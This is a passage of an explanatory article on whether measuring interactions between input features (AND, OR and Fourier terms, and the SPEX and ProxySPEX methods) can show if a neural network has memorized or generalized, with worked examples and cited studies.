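# Can interactions between input features show whether a neural network has memorized or generalized?

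## Lookup, rules and why a test score may not tell them apart

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure runs the program on many examples with known answers and adjusts the weights until the program's output matches those answers. Because training only requires this match, the finished network may have stored the examples, or it may compute something that also works on new ones. Researchers usually call the first memorization and the second generalization. One line of research tries to tell them apart by measuring how a network's output depends on combinations of input features, the separate pieces of an input such as the patches of a photograph or the words of a sentence.

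Addition modulo 10 keeps only the last digit of a sum, so 7 + 5 gives 2. Suppose two systems are trained on 80 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, chosen at random, and both learn all 80 answers. One stores the answers in a table and picks a random digit for any missing pair, while the other adds the digits modulo 10. Both are perfect on the training pairs, so testing them on those pairs can't tell them apart. On the remaining 20, the adder gets every answer right and the table gets about two, since a random digit is correct one time in ten.

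The score depends heavily on which pairs the tester asks about. If the questions come from all 100 pairs, the table scores about 82% without doing any arithmetic. If the system also looks up 8 + 3 when 3 + 8 is missing, it recovers between 14 and 15 of the 20 missing pairs on average and scores about 95% overall. It still cannot add; it only uses the fact that order doesn't change a sum.

| System | 80 training pairs | 20 other pairs | All 100 pairs |
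|---|---|---|---|
| Table, random digit if the pair is missing | 100% | about 10% | about 82% |
| Table that also tries the swapped pair | 100% | about 75% | about 95% |
| Addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A *lookup* is a computation that returns stored answers for stored cases and has no basis for answering others. A *generalizing computation*, or *rule*, also gives right answers on cases absent from training. A network has *memorized* a training case if its right answer on that case depends on the case having been in the training data. Because memorization is defined for each case separately, a network can follow a rule on most inputs and still have memorized a few exceptions.

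### What training and test scores can show

Developers usually split their data at random into training data, which they use to set the weights, and test data, which they hold back to serve as new cases. A network *overfits* when it does well on the training data and clearly worse on new data from the same source. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the textbook measure, the generalization gap, which is the difference between the share of training cases a network gets wrong and the probability that it gets a randomly drawn case wrong. The plain table above gets no training cases wrong and has an 18% chance of getting a randomly drawn case wrong, so its gap is 18 percentage points.

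Modern networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, this broke statisticians' long habit of treating a perfect fit as a warning of overfitting.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained the same kinds of network on two versions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cars and birds. One version had the true labels, and the other had a random label for every training photograph. Their small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs in both cases. On new photographs, it scored between about 86% and 89% after training on true labels, depending on which standard precautions against overfitting they used, and 9.78%, about chance, after training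 on random labels.

The result also held at the larger scale of ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes. A bigger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels there and classified 0.11% of new images correctly. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. When the researchers randomized only part of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted all of them, and the error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

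Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labels on *n* examples of *d* numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this is about 102,000 weights. Their small Inception network had 1.65 million. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to make a network of that size learn a rule.

A training score of 100% is thus compatible with either kind of computation. Networks must store random labels, but they seem to learn real data differently. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a network 100 times, each time from a different random start and for a single pass over the data. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. With random data, the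 examples differed much less. If a network simply stored each example, all of them should be about equally hard to learn, so the unevenness suggests that networks trained on real data use patterns that examples share.

Test data reveal a pure lookup if the test cases are new. They are much worse at revealing a *shortcut*, a simple cue that works on most training and test cases without the skill the tester wants to measure. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on ordinary test pictures, which kept this arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location instead of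 shape.

At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, location and the number of white pixels), and no test from the same source can tell them apart. This also happens outside toy problems. For example, some networks recognize cows well on grass but fail when the cow is on a beach.

A shortcut is a rule rather than a lookup. The location rule gives right answers on new pictures that follow the old arrangement, and it may use very few features, so a method that separates stored answers from rules would class it as a rule. Geirhos and colleagues do compare shortcuts with rote learning. In their example, Bob learns a history chapter by heart and outscores Alice, who understands the period, on a question about the number of Hannibal's elephants. Bob and the star-and-moon network both get good scores that mislead the examiner, but they would need different remedies.

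### Four things called memorization

The literature on memorization is large, and the word does not mean the same thing throughout. At least four phenomena go by that name.

**Fitting wrong labels.** *Label noise* is the presence of wrong labels in the training data, by accident or by design. Arpit and colleagues offer no formal definition of memorization and study instead "the behavior exhibited by DNNs trained on noise", DNNs being deep neural networks. The appeal is obvious: nothing in a photograph of a frog implies the label "truck", so a network that answers "truck" must owe the answer to training on that photograph. (Quoted noise levels run slightly high. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, note that a random draw among ten classes sometimes returns the right label, so that 20% corruption changes only about 18% of labels.)

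*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that such a network doesn't work like a table. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 40,000 four-digit additions and gave 5% of the problems a wrong sum. For 3012 + 2473, for example, the training data might say 7143 instead of 5485. Early in training, the network gave the correct answer to nearly all the corrupted problems, although the training data never supplied it. It switched to the wrong answers later. Even after the switch, the provisional first digit that the researchers read from the second-to-last layer matched the correct sum about half the time and the wrong label about a tenth of the time, before the last layer replaced it with the wrong label's digit.

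Ketha and Ramaswamy found something similar in image networks trained on partly shuffled labels. In all but one of their settings, information in the inner layers predicted the true labels of new images considerably better than the networks' outputs did. A network can therefore memorize wrong answers while its inner layers still hold a working rule, and a measurement of the network as a whole will pick up both.

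*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) defines an example's label as memorized if a learning algorithm gets it right after training with the example but would probably get it wrong after training without it. In the digit systems, removing one stored pair from training lowers the table's chance of answering that pair correctly from 100% to 10%, but doesn't change the adder's.

This is the closest of the four meanings to the definition given above, and it covers more than errors. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) estimated such scores for individual images and found that the high-scoring ones were a mix of mislabelled and atypical examples, so an odd-looking chair with the correct label can count as memorized. The 2019 paper argues that a network may have to memorize rare cases to get close to the best possible accuracy on new data, because the training data contain too few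 of them for it to learn a rule.

**Reproducing text word for word.** Researchers often test a language model for memorization by giving it the opening of a passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the exact continuation. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses this test and points out that models very often learn a fact without being able to recite any document that contains it. A model can also pass the test without having memorized the passage. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) observe in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* that a model could count from 1 to 1,000 by simple reasoning, even though that string may well be in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) asks for a matched comparison with unseen text before such a test is used to claim memorization, and warns that near-copies of training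 text do not count as unseen.

A model may answer an evaluation question from memory because the question, or a near copy, was in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that one public model wrote out 96% of the programming problems in a standard test, including their solutions. The model dropped from first to last of four when leaked items earned no credit. That penalty is severe, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes between storing a test item and having the stored item change the answer.

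Researchers often use studies of one of these phenomena as evidence about another. Ghosh and colleagues show how misleading this can be. They trained a language model on strings from an artificial language and applied three measures of memorization to three strings that occurred with different frequency. One measure, based on how well the model reproduces a string, showed that the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 passes over the data, and the others after 10 and 12. The other two measures, which compare the model with one trained without the string, gave the opposite order. They differ because a frequent string shares more of its patterns with other strings, so a model can produce it fairly well without training on it.

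Other papers draw the boundaries differently. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) cites work that classes shortcut learning as "heuristic memorization". Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use "memorization" both for image networks that fit random labels and for language models that recite text. They tested both and found a similar pattern in the weights, which is some evidence for grouping them. They also place factual recall and arithmetic somewhere between pure recitation and pure reasoning. How dependence on one example relates to the other types was still unexplored, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). A result about networks trained on shuffled labels may also hold for a language model that recalls an exam question, but that needs to be tested.

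### The proposal

To return a stored answer, a network has to recognize the stored case, and telling one photograph from 50,000 others should take many features at once. Applying a rule should take only a few. For example, wheels and a windscreen suggest a car in almost any picture. If a researcher hides parts of the input in different combinations and records how the output changes, stored answers should show up as effects that need many features together, and rules as effects that need only a few. Such a joint effect is called an interaction, and the number of features in it is its order.

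*Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) argued that high-order interactions carry over to new data less well than low-order ones. Most recently, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) made the same argument in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They trained two image networks on separate halves of a dataset and counted an interaction as generalizable if it appeared in both networks. Measured by strength, more than 70% of the single-feature effects generalized, compared with about 33% of the six-feature effects. They also report that medium- and high-order interactions grow while a network overfits.

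*Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) calls the emergence of high-order interactions a typical sign of overfitting and adds that they appear on only some inputs. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) says that too many high-order interactions on an input suggest that the network generalizes poorly on that input.

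These claims differ in strength. Overfitting is a property of a whole network, and a trend across a network can be real but provide little evidence about any one of its answers. Separately, in the digit example, hiding one digit of a pair leaves every answer from 0 to 9 equally likely, so the adder needs both digits jointly, just as the table does. With only two features, the table cannot use higher-order interactions than the adder, so the proposed signal cannot tell them apart.

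We therefore need evidence on three questions. Does the strength of high-order interactions track memorization on average, across a whole network or training run? If so, can it also be used to tell whether a single answer is memorized? And does it still work when the rule itself depends on many features at once?

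## How interactions between inputs are measured

To test the proposal, researchers need to measure the joint effect of several features on one answer. The studies behind the proposal use a measure from game theory. John Harsanyi defined it in 1963 as what a coalition of players gains beyond the gains of the smaller coalitions inside it. In these studies, the players are features and the gain is a change in the network's output.

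### AND interactions

To measure interactions, a researcher chooses one input, such as a sentence or a photograph, and *n* of its features. *Masking* a feature means replacing it with a neutral value, which removes its information. The researcher runs the network on all 2^*n* combinations of masked and visible features, from the fully masked version to the original input. For each version, the researcher records one number, the output *v*, such as the network's score for a particular answer.

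Write *x_T* for the version in which only the features in the set *T* are visible. The AND interaction of a set *S* is then

*I*(*S*) = Σ_{*T* ⊆ *S*} (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) · *v*(*x_T*)

where |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, the order of the interaction. The sum runs over every subset *T* of *S*, including the empty set and *S* itself. An output counts with a plus sign if its version lacks an even number of the features in *S*, and with a minus sign if it lacks an odd number.

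Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, discuss a film review that contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Take only "never" and "fails" as features, and suppose that a network gives the following scores for "this review is positive". (The numbers are invented.)

| Visible words | Output *v* |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 |
| "never" | −0.8 |
| "fails" | −1.8 |
| both | 1.2 |

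The interaction of "never" alone is −0.8 − 0.2 = −1.0, and that of "fails" is −1.8 − 0.2 = −2.0. The interaction of the pair is 1.2 − (−0.8) − (−1.8) + 0.2 = 4.0. Each word alone lowers the score, but the score with both words is 4.0 higher than adding their separate effects would give. A third-order interaction combines eight outputs in the same way, and a tenth-order one combines 1,024.

The other words of the sentence stay visible throughout. Suppose the effect needs "never", "fails" and "impress" together. Because "impress" stays visible, the effect is measured as an interaction of order two. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) warn in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that such an analysis explains only what the network does with the selected features. The measured order counts only those features, so an effect can depend on many more features than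 its order indicates.

### OR interactions and the sparsest mixture

Some effects need only one of several features. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", where either word is enough to make the review negative. Suppose either word alone lowers the score by 2, and both together also lower it by 2. The AND formula needs three terms, −2 for each word and +2 for the pair to correct the double counting.

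Li and Zhang therefore add OR interactions, which take effect when at least one feature of the set is visible. For a non-empty set *S* within the set *N* of all chosen features, the formula is

*I*_or(*S*) = −Σ_{*T* ⊆ *S*} (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) · *v*(*x*_{*N*∖*T*})

The OR formula starts from the complete input and masks members of *S*, whereas the AND formula starts from the fully masked input and reveals them. In the example, the OR formula gives −2 for the pair and 0 for each word, so it needs one nonzero term where the AND formula needs three.

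A real network may contain both kinds of effect, so the researchers split its output on each masked input into two parts, one described by AND interactions and the other by OR interactions. They choose, from infinitely many possible splits, the one with the smallest sum of the absolute values of all interactions. Minimizing this sum tends to make many interactions exactly zero. To remove more small interactions, they also let the reconstructed outputs differ slightly from the real ones. Li and Zhang suggest a tolerance of 5% of the difference between the outputs for the original and the fully masked input.

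The penalty doesn't always determine a unique solution. All four rows below reproduce the outputs of the "never fails" example exactly (the rows omit the constant 0.2).

| Description | "never" | "fails" | Pair, AND | Pair, OR | Total strength | Share at order two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | −1 | −2 | +4 | none | 7 | 57% |
| OR only | +3 | +2 | none | −4 | 9 | 44% |
| First mixture | 0 | −1 | +3 | −1 | 5 | 80% |
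| Second mixture | +1 | 0 | +2 | −2 | 5 | 80% |

The lowest possible total is 5, and both mixtures shown here have it. "Never" has no effect of its own in the first mixture but a positive effect in the second, so there is no single answer to what "never" contributes.

The same happens with real networks. Chen and colleagues fitted the mixture twice to the same sentence and the same copy of BERT, a language model, starting the optimization from different values. Only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions in one fit were also among the 100 strongest in the other. To address this, they fit several networks at once. For each set of features, the penalty applies mainly to the network in which the interaction is strongest, so having the same interaction in the other networks adds little to the penalty. This produced more overlap between networks, but some of that overlap comes from the fitting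 method itself, because the penalty is lower when networks share interactions.

The interaction spectrum, which is the division of total strength among the orders, matters most for judging memorization. The two mixtures in the table differ in individual terms but have the same spectrum, so a study that uses only the spectrum may be less affected by this problem. The spectrum still depends on the choice of description. For the same four outputs, order two has 57% of the total strength with AND terms alone and 80% with either mixture.

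### The Fourier version

A second line of work, by Kang and colleagues, writes the output as a sum of parity functions. The Fourier coefficient of a set *T* is

*F*(*T*) = 2^(−*n*) · Σ_{*S* ⊆ *N*} (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*| · *v*(*x_S*)

An AND interaction contributes only to masked versions of the input in which its whole set of features is visible, while a Fourier term contributes to every masked version. The Fourier term's sign is plus if an even number of its features are visible and minus if an odd number are.

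In the "never fails" example, the constant is −0.3, and the Fourier coefficients are −0.5 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 1.0 for the pair. Revealing "fails" lowers the score by 2.0 when "never" is masked and raises it by 2.0 when "never" is visible. The Fourier coefficient of "fails" is 0 because it averages over both cases, while its AND effect is −2.0 because it covers only the case where "never" is masked.

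*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for converting one description into the other. The AND interaction of a set *S* is (−2)^|*S*| times the sum of the Fourier coefficients of *S* and of all larger sets that contain it. For the pair, this gives 4 × 1.0 = 4.0, as before.

The Fourier basis is orthonormal, so small errors in the outputs stay small in the coefficients, whereas in AND interactions they grow with the order of the interaction. Kang and colleagues say this growth is why an earlier search method that used AND interactions failed in practice.

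The same function can also look simple in one basis and complex in the other. An effect that is present only when ten features are all visible is a single AND interaction of order ten. In the Fourier basis, it becomes 1,024 coefficients of equal size, of which 252 have degree five and only one has degree ten. A single Fourier coefficient of degree ten can describe an output that is +1 when an even number of ten features are visible and −1 when an odd number are. Describing that output with AND interactions takes 1,024 terms, whose strength doubles with every order. So a finding about high-order AND interactions doesn't carry over to high-degree Fourier coefficients without a conversion between the bases.

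### An exact match that any function passes

If we add up the AND interactions of all subsets of *T*, including the empty one, we get back the output for the version in which *T* is visible:

*v*(*x_T*) = Σ_{*S* ⊆ *T*} *I*(*S*)

This is known as *universal matching*. To prove it, we substitute the definition of *I*(*S*) and collect the terms that contain the output for some smaller set *L*. That output appears once for every set between *L* and *T*, with alternating signs, so these terms cancel and only the output for *T* remains.

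The proof applies to any function, because the formula only rewrites a list of 2^*n* outputs as a list of 2^*n* interactions. It works for a neural network, a rule, a lookup or 1,024 numbers drawn at random. Chen and colleagues prove that the match is also exact for mixtures of AND and OR terms, whatever the split, and note that it holds even if the fit has not reached its optimum. The Fourier sum also reproduces every function exactly. An exact match with all the terms is therefore no evidence that the network computes its answer by detecting these sets of features.

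Li and Zhang (2023), who helped develop the method, warn in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* that the interactions may be "just a mathematical transformation" and look for evidence beyond the identity. In several kinds of network, a list of 30 to 100 frequent interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the strong interactions found on individual inputs of the same class. Two networks trained for the same task shared 50% to 95% of their strong interactions, depending on the threshold for counting as strong. For the same number of randomly chosen interactions, the figure was usually below 5%.

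Random numbers would fail these tests, so the interactions do reflect regularities in the networks. But the tests concern patterns that many inputs share, so they provide little evidence about an answer that the network learned from a single training case.

### How few interactions are enough

Ten features have 1,024 possible AND interactions. *Sparsity* means that a few of these account for nearly all the effect. Not every function has this property, although every function satisfies universal matching.

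Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved an upper limit on the number of strong interactions under three conditions:

1. No interaction involves more than *M* features, where *M* is smaller than *n*.
2. The average output over all versions with *m* visible features does not fall as *m* grows. (They measure outputs relative to the fully masked input.)
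3. The average output does not collapse under masking. With *m*′ visible features it is at least (*m*′/*m*)^*p* times the average with *m* visible features, for some positive constant *p*.

These conditions first give a bound on the sum of all interactions of a given order, which grows roughly like *n*^*p*. A sum can be small because large positive and negative interactions cancel, so the limit on the number of interactions also depends on the share of their total strength left after cancellation, and it is weak when that share is tiny.

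A test of the theorem on three language models used ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. The constant *p* was about 0.9 to 1.5. An interaction counted as strong if it was at least 5% as strong as the strongest one on the same input.

| Model | Strong interactions per input | Theoretical limit | Inputs that meet condition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 28.7 | 197.8 | 89.9% |
| LLaMA-7B | 50.5 | 293.2 | 84.5% |
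| Aquila-7B | 30.1 | 184.2 | 87.5% |

Inputs that violated the second condition had more strong interactions, between 43 and 80 on average, but these were still a small fraction of the 1,024 interactions.

Ren and colleagues defend the first condition by saying that an interaction among, say, 100 features would usually be an overfitted pattern, which networks don't commonly learn. That may be true of well-trained networks, but the condition makes the theorem awkward to use for studying memorization, because it assumes that the interactions that are supposed to reveal stored answers are absent.

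In their 2026 paper on symbolic patterns, Zhang and colleagues start from two conditions. The average output must rise with the number of visible features, and it must rise smoothly, meaning that the change from one step to the next may vary by at most a constant divided by *n*. They fitted mixtures of AND and OR terms to image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion weights and a network for three-dimensional shapes, using nine or ten features per input. The average number of strong interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models, out of a possible 1,024 or 2,048, and depended little on model size. The 100 strongest interactions accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the outputs across all masked versions of the inputs (*R*² = 0.997).

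The fitting procedure can itself set many terms to zero. A mixture for ten features has 2,048 adjustable terms to fit 1,024 outputs. For any outputs, even random ones, some solution with the smallest total strength has at least half of its terms equal to zero. The tolerance for small errors then removes more.

This can't explain the whole result, though. If the 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers, the 100 largest Fourier coefficients would account for only about 43% of their variation, far below 99.7%. The comparison is rough because the Fourier basis differs from the one used for interactions. Chen and colleagues also computed AND interactions directly from the formula, without a penalty, and most of these were negligible too. So a short list of interactions does seem able to describe how networks respond to masking.

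It is much less clear that sparsity shows anything about *how* networks arrive at their answers. Both conditions in the 2026 paper concern only average outputs under masking, and a lookup can satisfy them. For example, a program could store one photograph of a car in ten patches and score any other picture by the share of patches that match. Masking a patch of the stored photograph lowers the score by 0.1. The average output therefore rises in equal steps as patches are unmasked, and ten single-feature interactions of 0.1 describe the program completely. The program also meets all three of the earlier conditions, with *M* = 1 and *p* = 1, even though it contains no information about what other cars look like.

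A rule is not always sparse. Ren and colleagues list the task of deciding whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of 1s among the exceptions to their theorem. The rule is simple and covers every string, but it has as many AND interactions as possible, while in the Fourier basis it needs only one coefficient. Sparsity makes a description short enough to work with, but it does not distinguish lookups from rules.

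### Reaching hundreds of features

Each additional feature doubles the number of runs. Ten features need 1,024, twenty need about a million and a hundred would need about 10^30. An exam question can easily have a hundred words, so most texts are too long for the full measurement.

SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, works with up to about 1,000 features. It assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and that each of these involves few features. It treats finding them as a problem of recovering a message sent through a noisy channel.

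First, SPEX runs the model on 256 carefully chosen masked versions of the input. These runs give the sums of the coefficients in 256 groups, though they are far too few to measure each coefficient separately. Large coefficients are rare, so many groups contain only one, and the sum of such a group is close to that coefficient's value.

SPEX then identifies the features that coefficient belongs to. It repeats the 256 runs, each time switching a fixed set of features from visible to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its interaction contains an odd number of the switched features, so the repeats give each large coefficient a pattern of plus and minus signs. The switched sets come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, so the pattern identifies the features even if noise has reversed a few signs. For interactions of at most five features among 1,000, about 50 repeats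 are enough.

SPEX does this for three different groupings. When it identifies a coefficient in one grouping, it subtracts that coefficient from the groups that contain it in the other two. This often leaves another large coefficient alone in its group, and SPEX continues until it finds no new coefficients. For 1,000 features, it needs a little under 40,000 runs in total.

The result is a *surrogate*, a short formula that predicts the model's output for any mask. Kang and colleagues' conference poster gives an example for the "never fails" sentence, in which "never" and "fails" have weights of −0.45 and −0.61, their pair has +0.70, and the two together with "impress" have +0.97. On texts from three standard datasets, the surrogates predicted outputs under random masks up to 20% better than methods that give each feature a single weight. For one question about 128 sentences of text, the strongest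 third-order interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

Tens of thousands of runs still take a lot of compute for a large model. ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it uses another regularity, that strong interactions tend to come with strong interactions among smaller sets of the same features. Butler and colleagues took the strongest interactions that SPEX had found in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removed one feature at a time, and checked whether the smaller set was also among the strongest. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases.

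Gradient-boosted trees suit this kind of structure. They are sums of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and a tree usually splits on a feature with an effect of its own before it splits on combinations. ProxySPEX therefore runs the language model on random masks, trains such trees to predict its outputs, and calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees, which is quick and exact. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the accuracy of the trees. For equally accurate surrogates, the method needed about ten times fewer runs of the model than SPEX. (Butler and colleagues also used it with training images in place of input features.)

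Both methods have weaknesses at the interaction orders that matter for the memorization proposal. Kang and colleagues prove that SPEX identifies an interaction if the number of its features plus the number of misread signs is no more than a fixed limit. They set this limit at five because most of the interactions they encounter are smaller, so the guarantee doesn't cover an interaction among 20 features. ProxySPEX has no fixed limit, but Butler and colleagues report that its trees do badly on an artificial function made of ten five-feature interactions without any lower-order parts.

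A more basic problem is that random masking can miss interactions among many features. A random mask hides about half of the features, so an AND interaction among 20 features takes effect in about one run in a million, and a few thousand runs will almost certainly miss it. The usual accuracy check also uses random masks, so it won't reveal the omission. A surrogate could have an *R*² close to 1 and still lack the one interaction that decides the answer to the original, unmasked question.

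### Features, masked values and output scores

A researcher makes three choices before any of these calculations, and each can change the result.

Researchers must first decide what to count as a feature. Chen and colleagues use the phrase "raining cats and dogs" as an example of a fourth-order interaction, since the meaning "heavy rain" depends on all four words. If a researcher treats the phrase as one feature, the same effect has order one. In their 2026 experiments, Zhang and colleagues selected ten meaningful words or phrases from each text by hand. For images, they divided an early layer of the network into 25 blocks and used the ten with the strongest average activation, leaving the other 15 visible. Orders are therefore not comparable between studies that use different features, or between a short text divided into words and a long text divided into sentences.

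The value that replaces a masked feature should carry no information, but no value is uninformative for every input. In their tests of transfer, Li and Zhang replaced features in tables and colour photographs with the dataset average, features in images of handwritten digits with zero, and features in three-dimensional shapes with the centre of the object. Kang and colleagues replaced words with a special symbol for unknown words.

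In the digit images, zero is also the background colour. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the empty space on its left side. Masking an empty patch with zero does not change the image, so that patch cannot have any interactions, even if the network relies on its being empty. Other masked values produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the interactions then partly describe how the network reacts to unfamiliar inputs. Ren and colleagues mention earlier work that chose the masked value to make the interactions sparse, which is another way the procedure can produce sparsity.

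An interaction measures how far the combined effect of features departs from the sum of their separate effects, so it depends on the scale of the output score. Many of these studies use the log odds of an answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of all other answers combined. Suppose the log odds are 0 with two features masked, 2 with either one visible and 4 with both visible. The features do not interact on this scale because each adds 2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, which give an interaction of 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28, because a probability of 0.88 can rise by at most 0.12.

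The measured interactions also depend on which answer is scored. Zhang and colleagues scored the correct class for images and the model's own predicted next word for texts. If a network has memorized the wrong label "truck" for a photograph of a frog, its scores for "frog" and "truck" are different functions of which parts of the photograph are masked. Measuring only the score for "frog" may therefore miss the interactions behind the memorized answer.

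## What theory predicts for a lookup table and for a rule

An input with three features has only eight masked versions, so we can write down what a lookup table and a rule do on each and calculate every interaction by hand. Even these small cases cast doubt on the idea that a high-order interaction means the network has memorized an answer.

### Three features

Suppose a lookup table has stored one input with three features. It outputs 1 when all three are visible and 0 for the seven versions with at least one feature hidden. For any set of one or two features, the AND formula adds and subtracts only zeros, so the interaction is 0. For the full set, the formula also includes the output for the complete input, so the interaction is 1. The lookup table therefore has a single nonzero interaction, and it is of the highest possible order, as the memorization proposal predicts.

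As the previous section explained, such an effect spreads evenly over all the Fourier coefficients. Here, that gives eight coefficients of size 1/8.

The parity rule is the reverse case. It outputs +1 for an even number of visible features and −1 for an odd number, and it has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient but AND interactions of every order. For example, the interaction of a pair is 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 1 = 4. In general, *I*(*S*) = (−2)^|*S*|, which also follows from Butler and colleagues' conversion formula.

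| Set | Stored input, AND | Stored input, Fourier | Parity, AND | Parity, Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| Each single feature | 0 | −1/8 | −2 | 0 |
| Each pair | 0 | 1/8 | 4 | 0 |
| All three features | 1 | −1/8 | −8 | 1 |

So whether the lookup or the rule counts as simple depends entirely on the basis.

Most theory about learning deals with strings of bits, where researchers flip a bit instead of masking a feature. The arithmetic is the same if masking a bit means replacing it with its opposite, because masking different sets of bits in one string then produces every string of that length. But the masked versions of a photograph are a tiny and odd-looking subset of the network's possible inputs, so theorems about all inputs apply only loosely to measurements made with them.

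### High-order rules and low-order recall

A table of random answers is the extreme case of storage. With *n* features, a coin flip sets the output for each of the 2^*n* versions to +1 or −1. Every Fourier coefficient is an average of 2^*n* independent coin flips, so its square, called its *weight*, has expected value 1/2^*n*, whatever its degree. The number of sets with *k* features is the binomial coefficient C(*n*, *k*), so the expected total weight at degree *k* is C(*n*, *k*)/2^*n*.

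Random answers produce a spectrum with a hump in the middle. For ten features, about 66% of the weight is at degrees four to six and 0.1% is at degree ten. A single stored input has the same proportions because all its coefficients are equally large.

Three more functions are useful for comparison. The first is parity with more features than before. The second is a majority vote, which outputs 1 if more than half of the features are visible. The third is a stored fact that depends on two words. Suppose a language model has read in only one document that the (invented) painter Odile Varga was born in 1871, and it answers a question about her birth correctly exactly when both "Odile" and "Varga" are visible. The model has memorized the answer, because the answer depends on that one document, but the interaction has order two.

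The table compares all five for nine features, because the vote cannot tie with an odd number. The AND column uses total strength, the Fourier column uses weight, and both leave out the constant term.

| Function | Kind | AND strength at orders 5–9 | Fourier weight at degrees 5–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stored input, all nine features needed | lookup | 100% | 50% |
| Random answer for each version | lookup | about 71% | about 50% |
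| Stored fact, two features needed | lookup | 0% | 0% |
| Parity | rule | 86% | 100% |
| Majority vote | rule | 100% | 20% |

Neither column separates lookups from rules. By the AND column, the stored birth year, a lookup, looks the most like a rule of the five, and parity, a rule, looks more like a lookup than the random table does. The program in the previous section that compared new pictures with a stored photograph patch by patch was another lookup with only low-order interactions.

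The majority vote is perhaps the most troubling case because it is so ordinary, and many classifiers probably do something like it when they combine several weak clues. The vote's output is 0 whenever fewer than five features are visible, so it has no AND interactions below order five. From order five up, a set of *m* features has an interaction of size C(*m* − 1, 4), with signs that alternate with *m*. The size grows from 1 at order five to 70 at order nine. These large terms mostly cancel, so the output stays between 0 and 1. OR interactions give exactly the same numbers. In the Fourier basis, by contrast, 67% of the vote's weight is at degree one.

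The number of terms may matter more than their order. Parity covers all 512 versions with one Fourier coefficient, whereas the random table needs nearly all 512 coefficients. Another basis would not help much with the random table, because there are 2^512 possible tables of this size and almost all of them need a long description in any basis that a researcher fixes in advance. A rule, by contrast, has a short description in at least one natural basis.

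That basis is hard to find. The majority vote needs 256 terms in each of the AND and Fourier bases, although "count the visible features and compare the count with five" describes it completely. Seeing that it is simple requires thinking of counting, and so already having a good idea of the rule. Choosing the basis after looking at the function doesn't work, because any table takes a single term in a basis that includes the table itself. Concentration in a suitable basis can distinguish a rule from a large collection of unrelated answers, but not from one memorized case, because one stored input is a single AND term.

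### Why networks may avoid high degrees

These examples cover functions that a network *could* compute, but the better argument for the proposal concerns the functions that training tends to produce. Many functions fit any given training set. If training favors those with low degrees, high-degree terms would appear only when the data require them, as exceptions such as wrong labels plausibly do.

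*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) proposed this as the "low-degree implicit bias hypothesis" and supported it with experiments and some theory. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) developed it into a precise prediction in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. They train a network on all bit strings except those with a certain pattern, then test it on the excluded strings. They predict that the network learns the *min-degree interpolator*, the function that fits the training data with the least possible weight at the highest degree, then the least possible at the next highest, and so on down.

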